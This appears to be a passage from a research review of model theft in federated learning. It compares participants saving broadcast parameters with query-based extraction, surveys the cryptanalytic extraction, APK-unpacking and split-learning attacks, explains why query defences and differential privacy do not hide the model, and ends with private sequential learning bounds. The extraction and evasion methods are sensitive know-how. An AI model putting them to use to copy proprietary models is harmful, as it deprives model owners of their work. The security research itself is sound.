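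On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Ye tried three forms of sabotage against six ways of combining updates, with both numbers of attackers, and in all 36 cases the attackers' model was again less accurate than the unattacked shared model. On the easier collections the differences were small, and the attackers' model was occasionally slightly more accurate than the unattacked model or slightly less accurate than the damaged one. Sabotage therefore makes sense mainly for someone who cares more about beating the other participants than about having a good model. A participant who wanted the best CIFAR-10 model would have done better to train honestly and save the broadcasts.

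Sabotage also takes more resources. In these tests, 10 or 20 of the 50 participants were attackers, who shared their gradients with one another and held data as varied as everyone else's. They still relied partly on what the server sent them. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, where 20 per cent of the participants were attackers, their private model alone scored 49.27 per cent. Adding the copy of the damaged shared model raised that to 54.62 per cent, and adding the third model raised it to 57.55 per cent.

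## What separates copying broadcasts from querying a finished model

A learner that trains its model on other people's devices and then sells predictions can have the model stolen by insiders or outsiders. Kwon and Choi (2026), in *SentinelFL*, give the example of a crowdsourcing platform that recruits participants to train a model for a paying customer. They use "model theft" for a participant keeping the parameters, and "extraction" for an outsider copying the finished model by querying it. A company that collects the data and trains the model itself faces only extraction, because it never shares the parameters. According to Kwon and Choi, this is why defences built for such companies pay less attention to direct theft of parameters. Their own defence adds noise to what participants receive, and they still list extraction by outsiders as a threat to models trained with it.

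| | Keeping the broadcasts | Querying the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | During training | After deployment |
| What the thief receives | All the parameters | Outputs for inputs the thief chooses |
| Who sends the "query" | The learner | The thief |
| Effort | Joining the training and saving a file | A few queries for the simplest models, millions for others |
| Exactness | The parameters themselves, one or more steps behind the final ones | At best an equivalent network, usually an approximation |
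| Trace | An ordinary record of taking part | A log of queries tied to an account |
| What the thief still lacks | The last update, and certainty about which version the learner deployed | The original parameters, and usually the architecture |

In the literature on prediction services, the thief sends the queries, but in the mathematical work on training, the queries are the learner's broadcasts. A defence that makes extraction take ten times as many queries therefore makes more work for the thief, whereas a defence that hides the learner's result by sending ten times as many queries requires the learner to run ten times as many rounds.

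A thief who copies broadcasts also has to join the training before it ends, and can't go back for a round they missed. A thief who queries the finished model can start whenever the service is open and return months later with better questions.

### The cost of a million parameters

Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten classes and has one million parameters of 32 bits each. One broadcast contains 32 million bits, or 4 megabytes. A participant has every parameter as soon as the download finishes.

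A customer querying a finished model gets far less information from each answer than a participant gets from each broadcast. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, note that a label chosen from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits. With ten classes, that is 3.32 bits per label, so conveying 32 million bits takes at least 9.6 million labels. If the service returned ten 32-bit scores instead, each answer could carry up to 320 bits, and the minimum would fall to 100,000 answers.

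These figures describe how much information the answers could contain, and a real attack may need many more or fewer answers than they suggest. Biswas and colleagues warn that their bound applies to a single answer, not to the number a thief needs to recover the parameters. A thief who accepts a rough copy can stop early, but recovering the parameters will probably take many more answers than the minimum, because each answer partly repeats what earlier ones revealed.

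*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* reports using about 3 million queries (2^21.5) to extract a digit-reading network with 100,480 parameters, or roughly 30 per parameter. Each query was a list of 784 numbers, so at the attack's assumed 64-bit precision, a thief would send 18.6 gigabytes of inputs to recover parameters that fit into a 0.4-megabyte broadcast. At the same rate, a million parameters would take 30 million queries, which would have cost $15,000 at Google's minimum price in 2016.

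But that network had only one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and depth makes extraction harder. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) attacked a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters, close to the size in the example. They recovered a plus or minus sign for each of its 2,048 hidden units. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) explain that this experiment assumed the absolute values of the weights were already known, and that the existing method for finding those values had failed in practice beyond the third layer. Using only queries, their own attack recovered almost all the weights of two networks with eight hidden layers, but those layers had only eight units each, and the larger network had about 25,000 parameters.

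All these attacks need the model's raw outputs, and nearly all need its architecture (the number of layers and the number of units in each). *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need the architecture. It guesses the number of units in a layer, tries to recover the parameters using that guess, and looks for patterns that appear only when the guess is right or too large. Extracting a network with two hidden layers and about 55,000 parameters took 8 to 14 million queries. A participant in federated training already has the architecture, because the training program can't run without it.

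### How close the copies come

Attacks that use only labels do much worse on realistic images. Biswas and colleagues gave their attack access to the victim's gradients, hidden activations and some of its true parameters, none of which a customer would have. Even so, its copies of two classifiers of small colour images matched the originals' predictions on only 56 and 58 per cent of inputs.

Labels also reveal less about the parameters than scores do. Adding the same amount to every class's score, or doubling all the scores, doesn't change which class scores highest, so no number of labels can reveal the change. This hardly matters to a thief who only wants the predictions. It matters more that most query-based copies only approximate the original and disagree with it on many inputs.

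Ahamed, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack*, tested copying by query on models produced by federated training. In one test, ten participants trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. It classified 82.39 per cent of the test pictures correctly. A copy trained on the classifier's answers to 25,000 queries reached 68.94 per cent and agreed with the original on 68.38 per cent. The participants had trained on half of the training pictures and the queries came from the other half, so the attacker had about as many suitable pictures as all ten participants together.

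In that experiment, the federation sent the combined model back to the participants every round. Any participant could have saved a late broadcast and had a model nearly as accurate as the victim's, without sending any queries. Ahamed and colleagues tested only the attack through the prediction service.

Copying a broadcast has one disadvantage for the thief, because the copy matches the learner's own records. A learner that keeps its past broadcasts can compare them number by number with a suspect model. A match would identify the round, and the learner could then look up who took part in it. This might narrow a million phones to a few hundred, but it would not narrow down a group of five hospitals. A little further training would spoil the exact match, though the two models would probably still be very similar.

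### Why the defences against querying do not carry over

Xu and colleagues noted in 2020 that research on theft from deployed models does not address how to hide the parameters from participants during training. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences for language models by whether they inspect or change incoming queries, outgoing responses, or a suspect model that someone has already trained. Participants in federated training send no prediction queries and need no responses from the finished model, so most of these defences do not apply to them.

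Limits on use are the simplest example. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) recommends strict rate limits for each user or session. The closest equivalent in federated training is a limit on how many rounds a participant may join, but limiting broadcasts is much less effective than limiting queries. With the ten-class network above, a single broadcast gives a participant all 32 million bits of the parameters, while 1,000 queries give a customer at most 3,320 bits of labels, about a ten-thousandth as much.

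A provider can also make the customer's computer do extra calculations for each query, without changing the answers. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes such proof-of-work schemes. In federated training, the participant already does a good deal of computing for the learner. Requiring extra calculations for each broadcast would burden honest participants in every round, while a thief would need to do them only once.

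The learner can round the scores its service returns or add noise to them, but a participant already has its own copy of the model and can run it to get the scores at full precision. The learner could alter the broadcasts instead, as Kwon and Choi do, but then honest participants have to train from altered parameters. While a rounded score affects one customer's prediction, an error in a broadcast affects every update in that round and, through them, the model the learner is trying to build.

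Detecting theft by querying depends on the thief's queries looking unusual. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes two of the standard detectors. PRADA tests whether the distances between a customer's queries roughly follow a bell curve, as an honest customer's should. SEAT uses a trained network to spot sequences of very similar queries. A participant in federated learning sends only updates, and saving the broadcasts doesn't change those updates. A detector that wrongly accuses 1 per cent of honest participants will therefore catch 1 per cent of the copiers, which is no better than picking participants at random.

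Even when an attacker queries the model, detectors catch only some attacks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested detectors on two ways of gathering questions for a language model. Two detectors recognised an attack that generated its questions from templates and follow-ups. When the attack drew its questions from existing collections, the detectors could hardly distinguish it from ordinary traffic.

Methods that examine a suspect model carry over better, because they don't depend on how the thief obtained it. However, some providers put their watermarks in the model's responses, as patterns that a copier's model is supposed to pick up in training. A saved broadcast hasn't been trained on those responses, so the learner would have to put the watermark in the parameters before sending them. Watermarks of any kind help to prove a theft afterwards but do not prevent it, as *A Systematic Study of Model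 Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* points out.

The evidence that such methods work is mixed even for query-based copies. In experiments by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, marks in the responses often did not appear in the models trained on those responses. A method that compares a suspect model's answers to diagnostic questions with the victim's answers did not reliably rank extracted models above unrelated ones. That comparison should be easier with a saved broadcast, which behaves almost exactly like the original.

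Identity checks also carry over in part. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes access control among providers' defenses, and a learner that picks five hospitals can vet them far more thoroughly than a company can vet thousands of accounts. However, every participant that passes vetting still receives the parameters.

### Finishing an early copy with queries

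A participant may have only an early broadcast, perhaps because it left the federation or because the learner rarely selected its phone. It can then buy access to the deployed model and continue training the early parameters on that model's answers.

Ahamed and colleagues did not test this, but they did measure how much a good starting point is worth. They repeated the attack on the same ten-participant classifier with a network that had already gone through training, instead of one with random parameters:

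| Queries | Copy's accuracy from a random start | Copy's accuracy from a pre-trained start |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 52.12% | 66.88% |
| 10,000 | 59.19% | 69.70% |
| 20,000 | 66.03% | 73.65% |
| 25,000 | 68.94% | 76.12% |

5,000 queries from the pre-trained start gave a slightly better copy than 20,000 from a random start. A broadcast from the middle of training should be an even better start, because it has the victim's architecture and has already been trained on the victim's data. A broadcast from the first few rounds might be a worse start than a good public model.

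More direct evidence comes from split federated learning, a variant in which participants receive only the first layers of the network and the server keeps the rest. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) presents this as a way to stop participants from saving the whole model. A thief then has to reconstruct only the missing layers. When the server also answered prediction queries, existing extraction methods worked very well. With 2 million queries, a thief with only random noise and no real pictures could extract the model with high accuracy even when five layers were missing.

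Li and colleagues therefore recommend that the server refuse prediction queries during training. But it still has to send gradients back so that participants can update their layers, and a thief can learn from those. With five layers missing and a victim model that was 91.89 per cent accurate, their best attack reached over 90 per cent accuracy, and about 85 per cent without any of the original training data. In one of the most effective attacks, the thief kept the layers it had, replaced the missing ones with new layers, and trained the result on its own share of the data, without using predictions or gradients from the server.

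They also found that gradients are less useful when the server trains its layers from scratch, because the server's response to the same input changes drastically during training. A thief who waits for the deployed model avoids this problem because every query goes to the same finished network.

Queries can also help a participant who has saved several late broadcasts and doesn't know which version the learner chose to deploy. The participant runs the saved copies on its own data, finds inputs on which they disagree, and queries the service on only those. If two copies disagree on 30 pictures and the service's answers match one copy on 27 of them, those 30 queries are enough to show which copy is closer to the deployed model. So few queries wouldn't trigger any realistic limit or detector.

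### Copying the model from a device

Some learners put the finished model on their users' devices, where a user can copy it without having taken part in the training. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) describes how researchers do this to obtain real models for their experiments. They download an app's installation file, unpack it with a free tool called Apktool, and look for a software framework for running neural networks. If the app contains one, they search its files for the model and load it.

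Many developers have done little to stop this. *THEMIS* (2025), which proposes a way to watermark models already installed in apps, cites a study by Wang and co-authors in which most on-device models had no protection. *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021) cites a similar result by Xu and co-authors. These older findings don't show how many models are exposed today, but *THEMIS* indicates that researchers can still collect them from ordinary apps.

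A model copied from an app is complete. The attack in *Smart App Attack* (2022) needs a model's full structure and parameters, so it loads each extracted file and runs it on random data to check that nothing is missing. Developers can make extraction harder by disguising or encrypting the files, but an encrypted model still has to be readable when the app uses it, and someone who controls the device can watch the app as it runs. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a large study of weak protection in mobile apps, examined both the stored files and the running app. It assumes that the attacker has physical access to the device, as anyone with a phone does.

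This kind of theft does not fit the division into insiders and outsiders. An outsider can get the finished parameters by unpacking an app, while an insider in split federated learning doesn't have the whole model. Limiting queries and altering outputs are useless against both the app's user and a participant who receives the whole model, because both can run it themselves.

When a learner ships its model to users, hiding the broadcasts therefore mainly protects the model before release and any versions that never ship. That protection can still be valuable. Google took 38 days to train the Japanese keyboard model, and a competitor who joined such a project could have a nearly finished copy before the product came out.

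## Why most research on federated learning passed this threat over

In 2020, Xu, Xu and Yang wrote that researchers had made substantial progress in protecting data owners but had largely overlooked the privacy of the learner. Maity and Chakrabarti made much the same complaint in *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (2025). Both teams set out to fill the gap they described, so they had a reason to find one. Surveys and official guidance are more independent sources, and they mostly support the complaint.

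### "Privacy" meant the participants' privacy

Kairouz and colleagues define federated learning by how it handles data, with participants sending only "focused updates" that contain the minimum information the task needs. The definition doesn't limit what the server sends out. Their survey has one chapter on preserving the privacy of user data and another on defending against attacks and failures. Model theft fits neither very well, because copying a broadcast doesn't expose anyone's records or make the training fail.

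Later work often divides threats in the same way. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025), a paper on extracting private text from jointly trained language models, distinguishes security threats, which disrupt training or plant backdoors, from privacy threats, which steal confidential information. All its examples of stolen information concern the participants' data.

With that division in mind, a researcher can describe the thief's behaviour without calling it model theft. *Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020) describes a participant who saves the parameters from successive rounds and uses the differences between them to infer properties of the other participants' data. The attacker then has a copy of the model, but the paper discusses it only as a means of learning about the data.

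In *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026), honest-but-curious participants also want other participants' data. Researchers more often treat the server as the attacker. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) considers a server that reconstructs records from the updates it receives, and describes such leakage as the primary privacy concern in real deployments. Even the phrase "global model privacy" in the full title of *EIFL* (2026) refers to hiding the model from an untrusted server.

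Some encryption schemes build in this distrust of the server. In *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026), every participant gets the secret decryption key, while the server gets only the keys it needs to compute on encrypted updates. The paper assumes that participants are honest because they are organisations subject to privacy regulations, with little incentive to misbehave. But privacy regulations protect personal data, so a hospital that keeps a copy of the model might not violate them.

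### Models that participants were going to receive anyway

A participant gains little by copying the broadcasts if the learner plans to hand over the finished model anyway. Kairouz and colleagues' examples of training across phones include Apple's QuickType keyboard and a voice classifier for "Hey Siri", both of which have to respond quickly on the phone. They note that a learner may install a finished model on hundreds of millions of devices.

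Xu, Xu and Yang answer this objection in a footnote, where they say that users usually get access to the final model, but often only to its predictions. A stolen copy would then save the thief the cost of training and could reduce the value of the learner's own model, which they say can be worth millions. They don't name a learner there that works this way, so the footnote shows that the threat is possible but not how common it is.

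Keeping the parameters on a server also makes the product worse in some ways. Kairouz and colleagues point out that if the owner has to take part in every prediction, users face delays and use bandwidth, and the feature stops working in airplane mode. In the simplest arrangement, the user's input also has to leave the phone, even though the main attraction of federated learning is that data stays there. A company that chose federated training for privacy therefore has good reasons to put the model on users' devices.

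### Joint ownership among organisations

Organisations often join a federation to get the model. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, expect participants to want a reward, such as owning the jointly trained model. They also assume that an attacker who controls a participant has full access to the combined model, and therefore has its parameters before the attack begins.

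This applies to the usual kind of federation, in which participants hold the same sort of records about different people. In vertical federated learning, participants hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and an online shop might. According to Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, each participant then sees only the parameters for its own features and expects predictions as its reward. Giving every participant access to the full model is therefore a design choice, even among organisations.

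Joint owners can still wrong each other. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal adversary who falsely claims the shared model as its own intellectual property and deprives the other participants of their rights. *FLClear* (2025) proposes a way for each participant to put its own watermark in the model as evidence of its contribution. In these disputes the offender was entitled to a copy of the model but not to sole ownership, so hiding the broadcasts would be the wrong remedy.

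An agreement can also allow some uses of the model and forbid others. For example, five hospitals might agree that each may run the model on its own patients but may not sell it. Each hospital needs a working copy, so one of them could sell its copy to an outsider. Contracts and watermarks address that risk better than secrecy during training does.

### Research on model theft started with closed models

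Even researchers who study model theft largely overlooked the participant who saves the broadcasts, because their field grew out of attacks on prediction services, where the thief starts with no parameters. When they turned to federated learning, they kept many of the assumptions from that earlier work.

*A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a section on federated learning. The survey defines extraction as copying a model through query access to its predictions. It notes that participants download the global model in every round, yet it describes attackers in federated learning as generally lacking full access to the parameters. In its formal version of the attack, the adversary collects the gradients from every round and trains a substitute model whose gradients match them. A participant with the latest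 broadcast would gain nothing from this, because it already has the model that the substitute is meant to imitate.

Zhao and colleagues say that corrupt participants want other participants' private data. They recommend secure aggregation, differential privacy and encryption as defences, which they say aim to obscure individual contributions. Secure aggregation and differential privacy leave the broadcast readable. In the introduction to their later *Systematic Survey*, Zhao and colleagues mention attacks on federated systems that measure electromagnetic emissions or the timing of a processor's memory, but a participant can get the parameters much more easily by saving a file.

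Surveys of federated learning adopted the same idea of theft. In *Federated Learning Attacks and Defenses*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2022) place model extraction only in the prediction phase, when the learner offers the trained model through an API. They say that an attacker could steal models in transit during training, but the harms they mention are damage to the training and to participants' privacy.

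### What surveys and official guidance include

The official guidance covers only theft of data. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) published *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* in 2024, and the US standards agency NIST published its own version. The post describes attacks that recover training data from the updates or from the finished model, using the example of a group of banks training a model to detect fraud. Those banks might also worry about theft of the model, since a fraudster with the parameters could test transactions until one passed. Leaving this risk out is defensible because the post is explicitly about privacy attacks, but a bank that relied on it would not learn of the risk.

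A general survey, *Federated Learning* (2025), also omits model theft from its list of threats. *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (Fan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives it much more prominence. The paper covers federations that combine large general-purpose models with participants' smaller ones.

| Source | Main threats | Theft of the model by a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Kairouz and colleagues, 2019 | Attacks on users' privacy and on the model's performance | Indirectly, through a link between theft of deployed models and hiding broadcasts |
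| Lyu and colleagues, 2020 | Two kinds of poisoning and four kinds of inference about training data | No |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | Poisoning, inference, reconstruction, evasion and extraction | No; extraction comes after training |
| CDEI and NIST, 2024 | Recovery of training data | No |
| *Federated Learning*, 2025 | Inference, backdoors and data leakage | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Model extraction | Under that name, but corrupt participants seek data |
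| Fan and colleagues, 2025 | Privacy attacks, and theft of local data or models | Model theft is a main threat, with watermarking as the answer |
| Raj P V and colleagues, 2026 | Impaired performance and stolen information | Only as a false claim of ownership |

The 2019 survey covers every element of the threat, but in separate places. Its table of adversaries includes a participant that reads every broadcast it receives. A section called "Concealing the Iterates" (an iterate is the version of the model after each round) suggests sealed hardware or encryption to stop participants reading them. Theft comes up two headings later, in a short section about restricting access to a deployed model. Kairouz and colleagues say that problem is closely related to hiding the iterates during training, but they don't describe a participant that keeps the last broadcast as a substitute for the finished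 model.

Kairouz and colleagues discuss iterates, the intermediate versions of the model, mainly in terms of users' privacy. They expect differential privacy to protect people better against someone who sees only the final model than against a participant who also sees the iterates, so hiding the iterates might help the people who supply data as well as the learner. Other researchers had studied this difference in protection for convex problems, a mathematically simple class, but Kairouz and colleagues considered it unclear whether the results carried over to harder ones.

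Lyu and colleagues also noticed that the broadcast gives any malicious participant access to the model, but they concluded instead that the learner needs extra protection against evasion attacks, which use the parameters to find inputs that fool the model. They left those attacks out of their survey. One of the three, Qiang Yang, also co-wrote the 2025 review by Fan and colleagues, which makes watermarking against model theft one of its ten problems. The newer review deals with foundation models, some of them proprietary. This probably explains part of the change, because the party that brings such a model to the federation has something valuable to lose before training starts.

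The change is far from complete. Raj P V and colleagues say that participants typically have access to the model, but still define extraction as querying a trained one. In their table of adversaries, participants "observe the global model", while external attackers make replicas. Designers of new systems have been more explicit about this threat. *FuSeFL* (2025) makes preventing model theft during training one of its goals, because the model may be proprietary.

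### Why differential privacy does not prevent theft

Differential privacy appears in most of these works as a leading defence, so a learner might assume that it also protects the model. Written out formally, its definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only by one participant's records. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

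P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, the resulting model reveals little about whether that participant took part. The inequality does not limit how closely a thief's copy can match the learner's model, so the copy could even be identical.

Suppose a learner wants the average hospital stay of 10,000 patients, and no stay is longer than 30 days. Removing one patient can change the average by at most 30/10,000, or 0.003 days. A standard method adds random noise with an average size of 0.003/ε days. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the published average is typically wrong by about four minutes. The noise hides any single patient's stay quite well, but a thief who copies the average still gets a very accurate estimate.

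To make the thief's copy wrong by half a day on average, the learner would need about 170 times as much noise (ε = 0.006), and the learner's own answer would then be wrong by half a day too. The same holds for training with differential privacy alone, because each round continues from the noisy update, as *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) describes.

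When there are few participants, noise can noticeably reduce the accuracy of both the model and any stolen copy. With more participants, training requires less noise relative to the signal, so large federations can combine strong privacy for each person with an accurate model. That accuracy also makes the model more valuable to a thief.

Xu, Xu and Yang use the example of price tests to separate the two aims. A method can protect the customers by hiding what each of them would pay, which may be far from the final price. It still fails to protect the company if a competitor who joins the tests can learn the final price.

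Differential privacy does limit one consequence of theft, the exposure of participants' data. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues explain that nothing done to a differentially private result afterwards can weaken the guarantee. If a thief retrains the model or passes it on, the copy still reveals no more about any one participant's data than the guarantee allows. The method therefore makes a model safer to release, but it does not keep the model secret.

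### Where the neglect is justified

In many federations, hiding the model from participants would defeat the project's purpose. Describing their access as a security flaw would encourage burdensome defences against people doing what they agreed to do.

If research effort is limited, protecting participants' data also seems more urgent than protecting the model. A patient whose records leak cannot take them back and probably had no say in how the system worked. The learner chose to broadcast its model, and it can choose its partners and negotiate terms with them.

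Open broadcasts can even protect the participants. A malicious server may alter the model so that their updates reveal more about people's data. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* cites research in which participants could detect such changes by inspecting the model. If the learner hid the parameters, participants would lose this check and have to trust the server or find another way to verify what it sent.

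Finally, hiding the model during training may not keep it secret for long, because an adversary can often reconstruct hidden parameters from predictions alone, as Kairouz and colleagues note. This argument is strong for simple models but much weaker for large networks, which are far harder to copy by querying.

Together these arguments justify ignoring the threat where participants may keep and use the final model without restriction, as in a consortium of equal owners or a project that will publish its parameters. They also justify ignoring most of the risk for a company that ships its model to phones.

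These reasons don't justify passing over this threat when a learner recruits participants to train a model and then sells only predictions, like the crowdsourcing platform in *SentinelFL*. They also don't apply when some members of a federation have no right to the trained model. Kairouz and colleagues mention drug discovery among the uses of training between organisations. If rival drug companies supplied data for a fee while one sponsor kept the model, every broadcast would give the rivals something the contract was meant to withhold.

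## The cost of hiding a search from an observer, 2018 to 2021

A learner that wants to keep its model private can't stop participants from saving what it sends, but it can try to mislead them by mixing its real queries with decoys that suggest the answer lies elsewhere. Decoys do nothing to improve the model, so the learner should send as few as possible. Between 2018 and 2021, a few researchers worked out the minimum almost exactly, though for searches far simpler than training a network.

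In the problem posed by *Private Sequential Learning* (Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu, 2018), a learner wants to find a number X* between 0 and 1. For each query, it names a number q and learns only whether X* is at least q. An adversary knows the learner's method and sees every query in order, but doesn't see the answers. In one of the paper's examples, the learner is a shopper searching an online shop for an item of the ideal size. The shop sees which items the shopper views, but not whether the shopper found each one too big or too small.

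### Bisection and the full grid

The fastest way to search is bisection, in which the learner always asks about the midpoint of the interval that remains. Suppose X* is 0.30:

| Query | Answer (hidden from the adversary) | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Yes | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | No | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | No | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | Yes | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

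The adversary can work out each hidden answer from the query that follows it. The second query was 0.25 rather than 0.75, so the first answer must have been no. Only the last answer stays secret, which leaves the adversary with an interval twice as wide as the learner's. If the adversary uses the last query, 0.28125, as its estimate of X*, it will be within 1/32 of the true value.

The learner could instead ask about 1/32, 2/32 and so on up to 31/32. This also gives it an interval 1/32 wide, and the adversary learns nothing, because the learner chose all 31 queries in advance. But for a final interval of width ε, the grid takes 1/ε − 1 queries, while bisection takes only log(1/ε) (all logarithms in this section are to base 2). Halving ε adds one query to the bisection and roughly doubles the size of the grid.

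### What counts as accurate and private

A method is ε-accurate if the learner's final estimate always lies within ε/2 of X*. The adversary succeeds if its guess lies within δ/2 of X*. A third number, L, sets how much protection the learner wants. Privacy has two definitions.

In the Bayesian version, X* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and both sides know this. The method is (δ, L)-private if every possible adversary satisfies

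P(|guess − X*| ≤ δ/2) ≤ 1/L.

With L = 8, for example, no adversary has more than a one-in-eight chance of success. This guarantee is possible only if δ is at most 1/L, because an adversary that ignores the queries and always guesses 0.5 succeeds with probability δ.

In the deterministic version, X* is fixed and has no probability distribution. Tsitsiklis and colleagues define the information set as all values of X* that could have led to the queries the adversary saw. The method is (δ, L)-private if covering the information set always takes at least L intervals of width δ.

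They rejected two simpler measures. One was the distance between the smallest and largest values in the set. This can be large even when the set consists of two short stretches, and an adversary that picks one of them will be right half the time. The other was the set's total length, which can be tiny even when the set consists of many tiny pieces spread so far apart that the adversary has little chance of picking the right one.

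Tsitsiklis and colleagues also prove that counting intervals is equivalent to setting a limit on an adversary's guesses. The method is private if no adversary can guess correctly with probability above 1/L for every value in the information set. An adversary that does very well on almost all the values but badly on a few therefore fails, which makes the learner's task much easier than in the Bayesian version.

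### Hiding one search among several

In the Bayesian version, the learner can hide its search among copies. Take X* = 0.30 again, with L = 2. The learner first asks about 0.5. It then sends every query twice, once in each half: 0.25 and 0.75, then 0.375 and 0.875, then 0.3125 and 0.8125, then 0.28125 and 0.78125. The adversary can tell that X* is near 0.28 or near 0.78, but has only a one-in-two chance of guessing which. The learner uses nine queries instead of five.

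Tsitsiklis and colleagues call this method replicated bisection. With L copies it takes L log(1/(Lε)) + L − 1 queries, so the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to L. The copies hide only which search is real, so the adversary still learns where X* lies within its section of the interval. Xu (2019), in *Query Complexity of Bayesian Private Learning*, shows that the method is therefore never differentially private. Differential privacy does not guarantee that a learner's result is hidden either.

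In a larger example, ε = 2^(−20) (about a millionth), δ = 2^(−10) (about a thousandth), and L = 8. Bisection takes 20 queries. Replicated bisection takes 143, with seven to divide the interval into eighths and then eight in each of 17 rounds.

In 2020, Xu and colleagues (Kuang Xu again, with Jiaming Xu and Dana Yang) found that much of this effort is unnecessary. An adversary that knows only that X* lies somewhere in an interval of width Lδ has a 1/L chance of guessing it closely enough, and the definition allows that. The learner can therefore search openly until it reaches this width, and start hiding only then. Their strategy has two phases:

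1. **Pure learning.** The learner bisects without any decoys until the remaining interval has width Lδ. In the example this takes log(1/(Lδ)) = 7 queries and leaves an interval 1/128 wide.
2. **Private refinement.** The learner divides this interval into eight pieces with seven more queries, so that each piece has width δ. It then bisects the piece that contains X* and sends matching queries in the other seven. Each round of eight queries halves the width, and ten rounds bring it from 2^(−10) to 2^(−20).

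The total is 7 + 7 + 80 = 94 queries. The published upper bound is 102, because it includes an eleventh round that the learner may need when ε and δ don't divide so evenly. Leaving out the smaller terms, the cost is about

log(1/(Lδ)) + L log(δ/ε),

or 7 + 80 = 87 in the example.

The number of queries needed depends heavily on how rough a copy the learner must prevent. If it must prevent only copies nearly as precise as its own result (δ = 2ε), the upper bound falls to 39 queries. Preventing even very rough copies (δ = 1/8) takes at least 119. A higher L also requires more queries. With δ back at 2^(−10), limiting the adversary to a 1 per cent chance of success would take about 1,000 queries, 50 times as many as bisection.

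### An adversary that picks a query at random

To show that no other method could succeed with far fewer queries, Xu analysed a seemingly weak adversary that guesses by picking one of the learner's queries at random. It ignores the order of the queries, even though that order can reveal a good deal. Under this strategy, called proportional sampling, the adversary is most likely to guess a region where the learner made the most queries.

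Picking one of the learner's queries at random works because the learner can't locate X* precisely without asking about numbers close to it. Narrowing an interval of width δ to one of width ε takes log(δ/ε) yes-or-no answers, ten in the example, so about ten queries must fall near X*. If the learner sends n queries, a random pick is near X* with probability of about 10/n, and keeping that probability to at most 1/8 takes at least 80 queries. Against plain bisection, where the last ten of the 20 queries lie within δ/2 of X*, this adversary succeeds at least half the time.

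The full proof loses some precision along the way. Xu's bound is

L log(1/ε) − L log(2/δ) − 3L log log(δ/ε),

which comes to 160 − 88 − 80 in the example, or less than zero, so it rules nothing out. It becomes informative when ε is much smaller and δ and L stay the same.

Xu and colleagues improved the bound by using a slightly smarter adversary, which discards the first log(1/(Lδ)) queries, as these are unlikely to be close to X*, and picks from the rest. In the example it discards seven, the same number that their learner sends without hiding them. The rough calculation then gives 7 + 80 = 87, and the rigorous one gives 70. Any method that meets the Bayesian definition therefore needs at least 70 queries, and the two-phase strategy uses 94.

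### The deterministic version costs less and promises less

In the deterministic version, the adversary has to allow for values of X* that are possible but extremely unlikely. The learner can exploit this with a pair of queries ε apart, which Tsitsiklis and colleagues call a guess. If X* lies between the two queries, the learner has found it to within ε.

In their strategy, opportunistic bisection, the learner first makes L evenly spaced guesses. If they all fail, as they nearly always will, it bisects the section that contains X*. If one succeeds, it picks a section at random and fakes a bisection there, using coin tosses in place of answers. An adversary watching a bisection can't rule out that it is fake and that X* lies inside one of the guesses. The strategy takes 2L + log(1/(Lε)) queries, or 33 in the example.

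Xu and colleagues reduced this to 28 by placing the guesses along the path of the bisection, so that each failed guess also halves the remaining interval. After eight guesses, or 16 queries, the interval is 2^(−8) wide, and 12 more queries finish the search. If δ is larger than 2^(−L), guesses placed this way would end up too close together, so the learner spreads the later ones over a grid. The general cost is about

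2L + log(max(2^(−L), δ)/ε).

An accurate learner always finishes with X* between two queries at most ε apart, so the adversary can look for close pairs and ignore everything else. To leave L separate possibilities, the learner needs about L such pairs, which accounts for the 2L. Xu and colleagues prove that the example requires at least 22 queries in total, including those needed for other purposes.

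This protection does almost nothing against an adversary that will accept a tiny risk of error. With opportunistic bisection, the eight guesses together cover less than a hundred-thousandth of the interval. If X* is equally likely to be anywhere, an adversary that ignores the guesses and takes the last query of the bisection as its estimate succeeds more than 99.999 per cent of the time. Tsitsiklis and colleagues point out this weakness and offer the Bayesian version as one remedy. Another would be to drop values from the information set if they had only a small probability of producing the observed queries.

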